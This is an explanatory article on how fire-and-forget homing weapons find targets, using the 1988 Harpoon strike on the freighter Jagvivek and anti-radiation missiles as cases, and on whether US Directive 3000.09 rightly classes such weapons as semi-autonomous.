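# Fire-and-forget weapons and the question of when a human has selected the target

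## How a homing weapon finds its target

A fire-and-forget weapon is a guided weapon that needs no input from its operator after launch. Most carry a seeker, a sensor and processor in the nose that detect and track a target, and use its data to steer. Armed forces have used them since the Second World War against ships, submarines, aircraft, radars and vehicles. The person who fires one generally cannot call it back. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whom Lipton quotes in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* (2023), compares such a weapon to a police dog sent after a suspect. In 2014 states began to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Homing missiles became part of that debate because people disagree about whether the person selects the target at launch or the weapon selects it at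 the end of its flight.

On 12 December 1988 an F/A-18 from the USS Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at a US Navy target hulk off Hawaii. The missile, which carried no explosive, instead hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek about 80 miles northwest of Kauai, tore into the superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman. According to a Navy petty officer in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the aircraft had launched from beyond visual range of both ships, and the missile had a speed of 684 miles an hour and a nominal range of 65 miles. At that speed, it would cover its full range in under six minutes. The Navy said in a statement that the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target" (Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally hits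 Indian merchant ship, killing 1*, 1988).

The Navy and the freighter's captain disagreed about why the ship was there. The Navy said it had strayed into a closed missile range. The captain said he was steering a course the range had given him, and that the range had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear. Both newspapers went to print while the Navy's inquiry was still open. On either account, the pilot meant to hit one ship and the missile struck another, which matched whatever description of a ship the missile carried.

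US policy counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous on the grounds that an operator has already selected the target, DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Whether that description is fair depends on what exactly the operator chose at launch and how much of that choice still holds when the missile arrives, and both depend a good deal on how the missile finds its target.

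### From detection to impact

Military writers call the whole chain of actions a detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a fighter pilot attacking an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot never sees the other aircraft, or even a picture of it. A computer does much of the detecting and identifying, and reports a contact, typically from radar. The pilot then decides whether to attack that contact, based on its altitude and speed, the signals that mark an aircraft as friend or foe, and the general situation.

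After launch, the missile's own guidance takes over. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, a primer on homing missiles from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, divides a typical flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the missile gets up to speed on roughly the right path. In the midcourse phase, it closes most of the distance, guided by information about the target from an outside source. Strictly speaking, the missile becomes fire-and-forget only when it no longer needs these updates. In the terminal phase, which may begin anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact, the seeker supplies the data. Shorter-range missiles often skip the midcourse phase.

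When the seeker switches on, it compares what it senses with a target profile, a stored set of features such as a radar signal or a vehicle's shape. If something matches, the seeker locks on and tracks that one object. The missile then steers by a guidance law, a rule that turns the seeker's measurements into steering commands. Proportional navigation is among the oldest of these rules and is still in wide use. If the line from the missile to the target keeps a constant direction while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. If the line rotates, the missile turns in proportion to how fast it rotates, until the rotation stops. This process reduces the distance by which the missile misses the tracked object, but it does not check whether that object is the right one. The Harpoon that hit the Jagvivek was accurate in the sense that it reached the object its seeker was tracking.

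### Lock-on before and after launch

A weapon locks on before launch if its seeker is tracking the target when the shooter fires. The shooter has then committed the weapon to one object, and the flight is usually short. Decoys can still draw the seeker away, and militaries put a lot of effort into them.

With lock-on after launch, the weapon flies to a point in space and only then switches its seeker on. Designers use this mode because weapons can often fly farther than their seekers can detect a target. A radar transmitter small and light enough to fit in a missile has limited power, so Palumbo notes that other guidance must usually bring an active radar missile close to the target first. This loosens the link between the shooter's decision and what the weapon hits. In the air-to-air case, Scharre and Horowitz write, a missile in this mode holds no data on the particular aircraft that the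 pilot intends to hit. Its seeker will lock on to any object that meets its parameters.

The pilot therefore controls the geometry. The seeker can detect and lock on to objects only within an area or volume called the acquisition basket. The basket's size depends on the seeker's range and field of view, and its position depends on where the weapon is and which way it points when the seeker switches on. Pilots follow tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the rules and habits by which a force uses a weapon, which aim to have only the intended aircraft in the basket at that moment.

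The attack can go wrong in two ways. The target may be outside the basket, in which case the missile probably runs out of fuel and fails, or something else may be inside it. A wider basket makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely. Both become more likely with time, because a moving target has longer to leave the place where the shooter last observed it and other traffic has longer to arrive. Six minutes was enough off Kauai. The Navy would presumably blame the failure to clear the range, and that is fair, but it also means that the pilot's choice of the hulk could protect the freighter only if the sea around the hulk was empty.

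### Early homing weapons

Lock-on after launch is as old as homing itself. The German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of 1943 ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on a seeker made of two hydrophones, underwater microphones that picked up the noise of a ship's propellers. Scharre and Horowitz say crews used it much like an unguided projectile. A U-boat found an enemy ship, fired at it, and relied on the hydrophones to correct the aim. The crews did intend to hit a particular ship, but German practice suggests less confidence in the result. After reports of torpedoes circling back, U-boat command ordered crews to dive to 60 metres and go silent after firing, because the seeker could not distinguish their own submarine from the target. The Allies soon defeated many of the torpedoes with a noise-making decoy.

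Scharre and Horowitz also call the Wren the first guided munition, which seems to be wrong by some months. The Mark 24 "Fido", an American air-dropped homing torpedo, entered combat in May 1943, while the Wren was first used on a large scale that September. Watts (2006), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*, dates Fido's probable first sinking, of the submarine U-640, to 14 May and credits the weapon with 37 submarines sunk and 18 damaged. The Bat, a US radar-homing glide bomb for use against ships, followed in 1945. The heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile was first used in combat in 1958.

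Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, contrasts submarines with tanks to argue that navies and air forces adopted homing weapons earliest where the target could dodge in three dimensions. A torpedo on a fixed course and depth had little chance of hitting a submerged submarine, so the US submarine force began turning to guided torpedoes before the Second World War ended. American tank crews could reliably hit other tanks with a gun, and in 2007 they still mostly relied on guns. Fighter pilots, whose targets also moved in three dimensions, persisted with the radar-guided Sparrow missile even though it performed dismally over Vietnam, when it used vacuum tubes and hand-soldered circuits. Solid-state electronics later made it reliable, and it was very effective in the 1991 Gulf War.

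### What a seeker can tell apart

Engineers classify seekers by the source of the energy they detect. A passive seeker detects energy that the target gives off. An active seeker carries its own transmitter and detects the energy reflected from the target. A semi-active seeker also detects reflected energy, but a transmitter outside the missile, often on the launching ship or aircraft, illuminates the target. Palumbo writes that the illuminating source in a semi-active system is "largely responsible for target selection". He also describes an active missile as autonomous once it has locked on, but this is ordinary engineering usage and does not settle how a policy should classify the missile.

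Seekers also differ in what they can distinguish. A seeker that homes on radio emissions can distinguish types of radar by their signals, but it detects nothing when the transmitter is off. A radar seeker can measure distance and closing speed as well as direction, which helps to separate large objects from small ones and moving objects from still ones, though two ships of similar size may produce similar radar returns. An infrared seeker detects a warm object against a cooler background and gives its direction, but does not readily give its distance. An imaging seeker uses shape, so it can distinguish a tank from a truck when the view is clear.

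A 2017 survey of autonomy in weapons by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that target recognition software had worked on the same principle since the 1970s, checking whether a signature matches a stored template. In most cases the software could recognise only large, well-defined military objects, such as tanks by shape and height or submarines by sound. False detections rose in worse weather or against cluttered backgrounds, and the systems could not detect whether civilians were close to the target. Machine learning has since changed what small drones can recognise, but the description holds for most of the missiles in service over the past eighty years. A person can choose one particular ship, but the profile in the missile normally describes a type of ship, so singling out the chosen ship depends on where the basket is and when the seeker switches on.

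### What a person can choose in advance

The problem does not arise with some guided weapons, because they do not search for a target. A GPS-guided bomb flies to coordinates, as do many cruise missiles, which follow a programmed route by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The person has chosen a place, and the weapon will go there even if the people or vehicles have left. This matters for cruise missiles, which can be in the air for several hours. Flying to coordinates does not work against a moving ship or an aircraft, so weapons for those targets home on the object itself.

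A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that can stay over an area until it or its operator finds something to attack. It may carry the same sort of seeker as a homing missile, and Scharre and Horowitz say its sensor and software need not be more sophisticated. The difference is that it flies longer and covers more ground. A homing missile has minutes of flight and a narrow view, so they argue that it is useless unless the shooter already knows of a specific target. Someone can launch a loitering munition knowing only that targets of some kind may turn up. Two weapons with the same matching software can therefore leave very different amounts for a person to decide.

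So there are four things that a person may fix before launch:

- an individual object, such as one aircraft on a radar screen
- a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, with the weapon or its submunitions dividing the group among themselves
- a class of objects, such as any submarine with a given acoustic signature
- an area and a time window, within which the weapon may attack

Real attacks combine them. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a sea mine from 1979 that released a homing torpedo, combined a place and a class. Its crew chose where to anchor it, and its designers made its sonar ignore surface ships and respond only to submarines, but nobody chose an individual submarine. The pilot off Kauai did choose an individual target, but his missile could act only on a class and a place.

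The dispute over fire-and-forget weapons is about which of these choices counts as selecting a target. Scharre and Horowitz count choosing an individual target or a specific group of targets, but not choosing a class of objects spread over a wide area. They say that if a seeker's lock-on were a selection, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This argument seems hasty, because a critic could accept that some old weapons did leave part of the selection to a machine, and add that short flights and empty seas kept the harm small. Their point about usefulness is stronger, but it shows only that the shooter must know of a target, which the pilot off Kauai did.

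Part of the trouble is that "select" can describe either a human's choice of target or a weapon's. Work (2021) uses it for both in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes that American forces have long trusted weapons with a "proxy to select and engage targets" in the last stage of an attack. He adds that the Pentagon still considers these weapons semi-autonomous because a human has selected the target or group beforehand. Both statements can be true, but they leave open whether the human's part amounts to meaningful human control, the contested standard that people, not machines, should determine in substance whom or what a weapon attacks.

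Choosing a group is the hardest case, because the group can break up while the weapon is in flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article from July 2026, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, its operators have in effect switched from choosing a group to choosing a class of target and an area, without anyone deciding to.

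## The US rule that classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous

US policy deals with the problem through definitions in the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive governs how the US armed forces develop, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions. It replaced the first version, issued in 2012 under the same title.

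Neither version of the directive bans any weapon. Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the directive only sets out when a weapon needs a review on top of the usual procurement process. The campaign group Human Rights Watch misread the 2012 version as a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and some Pentagon leaders misread it as a barrier to building anything autonomous. In practice, a weapon's class matters mostly because it determines who has to approve the weapon.

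### The definitions

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is still autonomous even if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In both versions of the directive, the operator is a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

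The two definitions are not quite opposites, because the autonomous one concerns what a weapon can do and the semi-autonomous one concerns what people intend it to do. A missile that locks on after launch could arguably meet both, since the pilot has selected a ship but the missile can find and hit a different one without further help. Critics such as the physicist Mark Gubrud have attacked the definitions for allowing missiles that in effect choose their own targets to be classed as semi-autonomous.

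The department dealt with the overlap by naming two kinds of weapon that count as semi-autonomous. The first automates parts of the attack, such as acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, timing the shot, or homing in on the target in the final stage of flight. A machine may do nearly all of this work as long as an operator decides which targets or groups of targets to attack.

The rule also classes a "fire and forget" or lock-on-after-launch homing munition as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are the ones an operator has selected. The classification of these missiles depends entirely on this wording, which has hardly changed since 2012.

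The clause applies when the seeker switches on, but it sets no minimum probability. On a literal reading, procedures that gave a 60% chance would satisfy it if nobody could do better. It also doesn't limit range, flight time or the size of the basket.

The word "targets" is also a little odd, since the glossary does not define it. A merchant ship is not normally a target, so a navy could meet the letter of the clause by keeping other warships out of the basket while ignoring civilian traffic. The drafters surely did not intend this, because elsewhere in the directive they required the armed services to minimise unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

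The Harpoon that hit the Jagvivek would have been semi-autonomous under these definitions. The pilot had selected the hulk, and closing the missile range was the procedure for keeping other ships out of the basket. The collision would also have been an unintended engagement. Both labels can apply because a missile is classed as semi-autonomous by how the Navy meant to use it, regardless of what it hit.

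### Procedure as part of the definition

Since the clause depends on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), nobody can classify a homing missile from its hardware alone. If a crew fires the same missile along a bearing, hoping a ship will turn up, the clause does not cover the shot because nobody has selected a target. To address such cases, the Department of Defense requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and to get specific approval before using or modifying it in a way that falls outside the categories exempt from review.

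The US rule is sensible, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether a force is following it. The force can change its procedures without modifying the missile, and it has good reasons to keep them secret.

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks, according to Just Security. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", a supervisor who can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. Their software might be able to attack without that decision, but the company and its customers have chosen to keep it.

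In 2023 the department added a rule for weapons with more than one mode. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the extra review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023), a line-by-line commentary by the leader of the 2012 drafting, takes this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the review. That is probably the aim, but the test again depends on what people intend, so it is unclear how the rule treats an ability that the software has but nobody plans to use.

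The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or weapons that an operator guides by hand, so these are classed as neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous. Work points out that the CAPTOR mine is therefore not officially an autonomous weapon, even though it attacked submarines that no person had picked out.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Scharre considers the core definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons unchanged in substance. The department did change several provisions around them, and some of these bear on homing missiles:

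| Provision | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target or group "for engagement" |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a class or type |
| Limits on an attack | A timeframe that fits the intentions of commander and operator | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that fit those intentions |
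| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not then attack targets that no operator has selected | No separate rule |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |

Scharre does not discuss the new definition of target selection, and the change may have been only editorial. Taken literally, though, the new definition makes it harder to defend classing homing missiles as semi-autonomous. The earlier definition's "determination" that something is to be attacked sounds like a decision, which we would naturally attribute only to the pilot, while "identification" is closer to what a seeker does. A missile that compares several objects with a target profile and locks on to one of them has, in a fairly ordinary sense, identified an individual target for engagement. If so, every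 lock-on-after-launch missile selects its target, and the fire-and-forget clause is an exception to the general rule.

One reply is that the semi-autonomous definition lists "identifying potential targets" among the things a weapon may automate, so the department evidently thinks a weapon can identify an object without selecting it. On this reading, the operator identified the target for engagement before launch, and the seeker only has to find it again. This works well for a missile that is already tracking its target when the pilot fires, but it is less convincing for one that carries only a description of a type of ship, since it cannot check that it has found the same ship. It seems unlikely that the drafters wanted to reclassify eighty years of homing weapons by changing a noun, and the clause that explicitly classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous prevents that anyway. But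 supporters of the current classification cannot rely on the definition of selection alone.

Scharre calls the definition of a specific target group the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. Under the 2012 text, someone could have argued that "tanks of this model" was a group that an operator had selected. The new definition rules out that argument, which would have made almost any weapon that searches for targets semi-autonomous.

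A weapon may still choose among the members of a group. Work wrote in 2021 that once a human has approved an attack on a specific group, the weapon may destroy any target in it on its own and is still semi-autonomous. He was rejecting the argument, made by some readers before the reissue, that a munition that picks out its own tank breaks US policy because nobody selected that particular tank. The department's examples are a flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of vessels. All of these move together, and the directive has no provision for groups that separate.

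The loss of the rule on communications matters less than it appears to. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 procedure, senior officials could already approve a weapon that did not meet the rule. A weapon meant to pick new targets after losing its link would now count as having an autonomous mode, so it would need the same sort of approval. Designers no longer have a plain instruction, which matters for armed drones but much less for a missile that never had a link.

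Scharre describes the move from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" as a softening. The department also added a passage saying that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The department was arguably just being candid, because no amount of testing could ensure that a homing missile never hits the wrong ship. But the directive does not define an acceptable level.

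### The review that semi-autonomous weapons skip

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The first approval comes from the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment, that testing is adequate and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

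In 2023 the Defense Department also required reviewers to check, before development, whether a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. Scharre considers this an important addition because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong target.

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the three officials' review, so they do not have to consider how likely it is to hit a bystander, even though that is what happened in the Jagvivek accident. The weapon still goes through ordinary procurement, testing and legal review, and its designers must still try to prevent unintended engagements. The exemption would make sense if an operator's choice of target reliably protected bystanders, but that choice protects them much less well when the missile locks on only after launch.

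Other exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed or uncrewed vehicles, and some non-lethal systems such as jammers. These apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. The semi-autonomous exemption has no such restriction, so it also covers homing weapons for use against people. The Congressional Research Service describes the senior review as applying to both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text because that text exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons.

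For years the exemptions seem to have covered everything. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). But when campaigners asked in January 2023 how the department had used the process, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

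The Congressional Research Service has also become more guarded. In January 2025, its *Defense Primer* still stated that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. By March 2026, that sentence had been replaced by a note that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing such weapons or already had them. The change makes the old statement about the review a weak guide to what has happened since, though it does not show that the United States has these weapons.

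The service that wants a weapon normally makes the first judgment about its class. Before 2023, Scharre writes, nothing in the procurement process forced anyone to consider whether a weapon needed the senior review. The 2023 version of the rule calls for written documentation when a weapon is exempt, which Scharre likens to adding a box to tick. It also creates a working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only on request. A service that is confident its missile is exempt can therefore record its reasons and proceed without consulting the group.

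The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review for weapons that require it in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but Scharre notes that any one of them can now do so. Human Rights Watch considers the waiver a significant loophole. Congress has since made waivers a little less secret by requiring the Pentagon to notify it of each one. Most fire-and-forget missiles do not require the review, so the waiver does not affect them.

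### Requirements for both classes

A missile classed as semi-autonomous is still subject to the rest of the directive. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has not changed since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service, this requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require anyone to control it by hand. US diplomats prefer "judgment" to "control" partly for that reason. With a fire-and-forget missile, people must exercise all of that judgment before launch.

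The other, more concrete requirement is that a weapon complete its attack within a timeframe and geographic area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and space. He is right, but the directive gives no figures for those bounds. They depend on what the commander and operator intend, and a commander may intend very broad ones.

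A missile without a data link cannot get further human input, so it can comply only by ending the attack, for instance by destroying itself when its time runs out. Work writes that a link could have solved this problem for a search weapon that the Pentagon never fielded, but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

The limits on time and area are still useful because even a simple weapon can enforce them. A missile with a clock and a navigation system can detect that it has flown for too long or left its area, though it cannot distinguish the intended tank from another that matches the same profile.

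### How fast the search area grows

The time limit can make a large difference because the area a moving target could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. As an illustration, suppose that a drone crew loses sight of a tank and sends a weapon to find it again. The tank can travel at 30 km/h in any direction, which is half a kilometre a minute. After *t* minutes it may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of *t*/2 km and an area of π*t*²/4 square km, so ten times the delay gives a hundred times the area.

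Suppose also that other vehicles matching the target profile are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square km. The expected number in the circle, *n*, is then the circle's area in square km divided by 100. The chance that the circle contains none of them is e^(−*n*), by the standard formula for randomly scattered points.

| Minutes since last seen | Radius (km) | Area (square km) | Expected other matching vehicles | Chance of none |
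|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 | 5 | 79 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 20 | 10 | 314 | 3.1 | 4% |

So if the weapon searches everywhere the tank could be, the operator can be fairly sure after two minutes that it will find only the right tank. The chance that the circle contains no other match falls to one half after about nine and a half minutes and to nearly zero after 20, even though neither the weapon nor the operator's original choice has changed.

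A smaller basket makes the weapon hit fewer things, but it does not improve the odds that the thing it hits is the right one. Suppose the seeker can cover only 3 square km and switches on somewhere in the circle after 20 minutes. The chance that another matching vehicle is in the basket is then only about 3%, but if the tank is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the chance that it is in the basket is only 1%. The weapon will usually find nothing, and when it does find something, it will be a different vehicle about three times out of four.

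This shows a weakness in the fire-and-forget clause. The procedures in the small-basket case score well on the clause's measure because there is a 97% chance that the basket contains no unselected vehicle, but that chance is high mainly because the basket is usually empty. A better measure would be the probability that the weapon is attacking the selected target, given that it has found something to attack.

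The calculation is crude. Real tanks follow roads, stop, and turn back, so the area usually grows more slowly than this. Other vehicles cluster in columns and car parks instead of scattering at random, so a given area is more likely to contain none of them, but a weapon that does meet the wrong vehicles may meet many. Better profiles reduce false matches. An observer who keeps watching also helps a great deal, because the area grows with the time since the last observation, not the time since launch. If the weapon receives a fresh position two minutes before its seeker switches on, the first row of the table applies however long it has been in the air. A fire-and-forget weapon that flies without such updates does not have this advantage.

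The 20-minute row matches the delay in the *Just Security* example, in which Noah Tan imagines a drone swarm reaching a tank formation after it has broken up. At launch, the swarm is semi-autonomous because the operators have selected a discrete group. When the swarm arrives, the tanks may be anywhere in a circle of 314 square km, along with about three matching vehicles that were never in the formation. If the formation had ten tanks, roughly a quarter of the matching vehicles in the circle would be outsiders. That share would be higher if the operators had selected a single tank. But the chance that the circle contains no outsiders is still about 4%.

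Just Security says that sending the swarm to search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. It adds that if the swarm then violated the law of war, it would be unclear how to hold responsible the commander who approved the first attack.

The directive allows more than one reading of the case. If a group consists of the particular tanks that the operators saw, each tank is still a selected target wherever it goes, but the drones may be unable to tell it from any other tank. If a group is instead a set of vehicles that are together, the group no longer exists, and the swarm has no selected target left to attack.

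The limits on time and area offer a better solution. If commanders intend the attack to last only as long as the formation is likely to stay together, the drones would have to stop or request input once that time had passed. Commanders could also decide in advance that any tank in the whole circle is an acceptable target, but they would then be choosing a class and an area. Under the 2023 definition, that is an autonomous use and would need specific approval. The directive can therefore handle Tan's case if someone sets the limit before launch, but it does not require a tight limit.

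### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and must now review the directive every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI throughout national security but contains no instructions on how to define an autonomous weapon or a specific target group.

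As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. It might have completed one without releasing it. The law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but that notice would not necessarily be public.

A quiet revision would have a recent precedent. In April the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, which became known only when Bloomberg reporters saw it. NDTV carried their story in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told the reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

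Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department's new command for drones and other unmanned systems is due to begin operating by October 2027. The milestones she lists do not include a new directive, and the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

Outsiders disagree about what the update should fix. Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to the Pentagon about the revision, asked what protects civilians in host countries from both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also asked how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. These are good questions about homing missiles, because decoys have drawn them off course since 1943 and they are exempt from the senior review when classed as semi-autonomous.

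*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a broader definition that would bring software that chooses targets and directs weapons towards them under the directive in its own right. Such software would not change how a missile's seeker works, but it could change who selects the target. If software chose the target for a simple fire-and-forget missile, the missile would be semi-autonomous only if an operator had really selected that target beforehand.

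*Just Security* calls more narrowly for a clearer account of how tightly a specific target group must be bounded. This directly concerns the problem of the scattered tanks. The rule could, for example, limit how old the last observation of the group may be when the weapon begins its search, with a shorter limit where the targets move fast or similar vehicles are common.

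## Anti-radiation missiles fired at a known radar

An anti-radiation missile homes on radio emissions, usually those of an air-defence radar. The best-known is the American AGM-88 High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, which Scharre uses in his book *Army of None* as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites his figures of about 4.5 minutes of flight and 55 miles of range. The argument for calling it semi-autonomous is that a person directs the missile at a target, and it then has only a short flight in which to find that target.

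A radar is in one way easier to select than a ship, because it has to transmit to be of much use, and an aircraft's crew can often work out its type and direction from the signal before they fire. The Aviationist (2026) explains that computers on the aircraft sort emissions by known frequencies and other characteristics, using data that reconnaissance aircraft have collected. The aircraft then passes the target's parameters to the missile. These parameters are important because the HARM's seeker covers a very wide band. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Training System Plan for the AGM-88 High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1999), a single missile can attack any air-defence radar that the Navy expected to meet.

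The parameters describe a signal, and two armies may own radars that emit the same signal. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, both Iraq and the coalition against it used SA-6 and Hawk air-defence systems. A summary of US doctrine, *Multiservice Procedures for Antiradiation Missile Employment in a Joint Environment* (2002), warns that these missiles cannot be steered, may not home on the radar they were fired at, and cannot distinguish friend from foe. The doctrine therefore relies on the launching aircraft's sensors and its human operator to prevent friendly fire.

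### What the crew chooses in each mode

A US Navy training text, *HARM Missile*, lists three modes: target of opportunity, self-protect and pre-briefed. The pre-briefed mode is for "known or expected targets", and much of the difficulty with the label "pre-briefed" is that it covers both, though a known target is different from an expected one.

A target-of-opportunity shot is the clearest case of a person selecting an individual target. Parsch (2002), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, writes that the seeker detects the radar while the missile is still on the aircraft, and the crew can fire if they identify the emission as a threat. The crew may know only the signal's type and direction, but they are firing at one particular signal that the seeker has already found.

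In self-protect mode, the aircraft's warning receiver detects a threatening radar. Parsch says that an onboard computer then "decides which target to attack", sends the data to the missile and launches it. This wording may be loose, since a pilot presumably has to approve the launch. But if several radars are transmitting and the pilot approves whichever one the computer has put first, the pilot's only part in selecting the target is having a few seconds to refuse it. It is hard to tell from public sources how much pilots choose the target in this mode.

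For a pre-briefed shot, someone programs the missile with a type of radar and a location before launch. The missile climbs steeply, flies up to 150 km and, once it is close enough, homes on the radar if its seeker detects the right signal, which is called lock-on after launch. When intelligence officers have located a particular battery and it is still there, the planners have selected an individual target, and the missile only has to find it again.

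Crews can also fire in this mode when they expect a radar to appear. The War Zone's *How Ukraine Could've Quickly Put AGM-88 Anti-Radiation Missiles To Use* describes "blind" launches timed so that the missiles are overhead when friendly aircraft come within range of the air defences. If a matching radar switches on during those minutes, a missile attacks it. The article notes that planners would need only a rough idea of where air defences are operating. In such a launch, the planners have chosen a class of radar, an area and a short time window.

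Anti-radiation missiles are often fired pre-emptively. Lambeth reports that allied aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs in NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, and that well over half of the shots by crews suppressing air defences were pre-emptive. He does not say how many of the pre-emptive shots were aimed at a radar whose location was known. The Serbs had reportedly moved their SA-3 and SA-6 batteries out of nearly all their known garrisons before the first strikes, so it seems likely that planners often knew the type of radar and the general area but not the exact site.

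Scharre and Horowitz argue that a homing missile is useless unless the shooter knows of a specific target. Pre-emptive HARM shots count against this, because the missile can be useful without hitting anything. Air-defence crews who fear a HARM keep their radars off, so they cannot guide missiles by radar. In 1991 the coalition fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24 hours, and by the sixth day emissions from Iraq's air-defence radars had fallen by 95%. Over Kosovo, NATO had confirmed the destruction of only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries by the last week, yet Serb missiles shot down only two crewed NATO aircraft. Jamming and decoys also contributed to these results.

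The label can reasonably be defended by calling the batteries around one city a specific target group if they belong to one unit and the planners know roughly where it is. This defense is much weaker if the planners mean any SA-6 that transmits, because under the 2023 directive a type of target is not a specific target group.

### When the radar shuts down

The simplest defence against an anti-radiation missile is to switch the radar off. A US commander quoted by Lambeth said Serb crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then stop. A HARM flies at a little over half a mile per second, so it covers only about ten miles in that time.

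The Shrike, an American missile used in the Vietnam War, could not store the radar's location. If the signal stopped, the missile went off course, and according to The War Zone this easily happened even when the radar came back on. The HARM's designers made it faster, to give radar crews less time to react, and added an inertial navigation system. Once locked on, the HARM keeps flying towards the radar after the signal stops, though less accurately. A pre-briefed missile that never locks on is supposed to destroy itself so that it does not fall on friendly troops.

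After the radar shuts down, the missile is in effect flying to a stored position. This preserves the crew's choice reasonably well if the radar doesn't move and the position is accurate. But a passive seeker measures direction more easily than distance, so the position may be rough. Parsch writes that in the Kosovo war, NATO often could not use HARMs against radars near schools or hospitals because a missile might drift after losing the signal.

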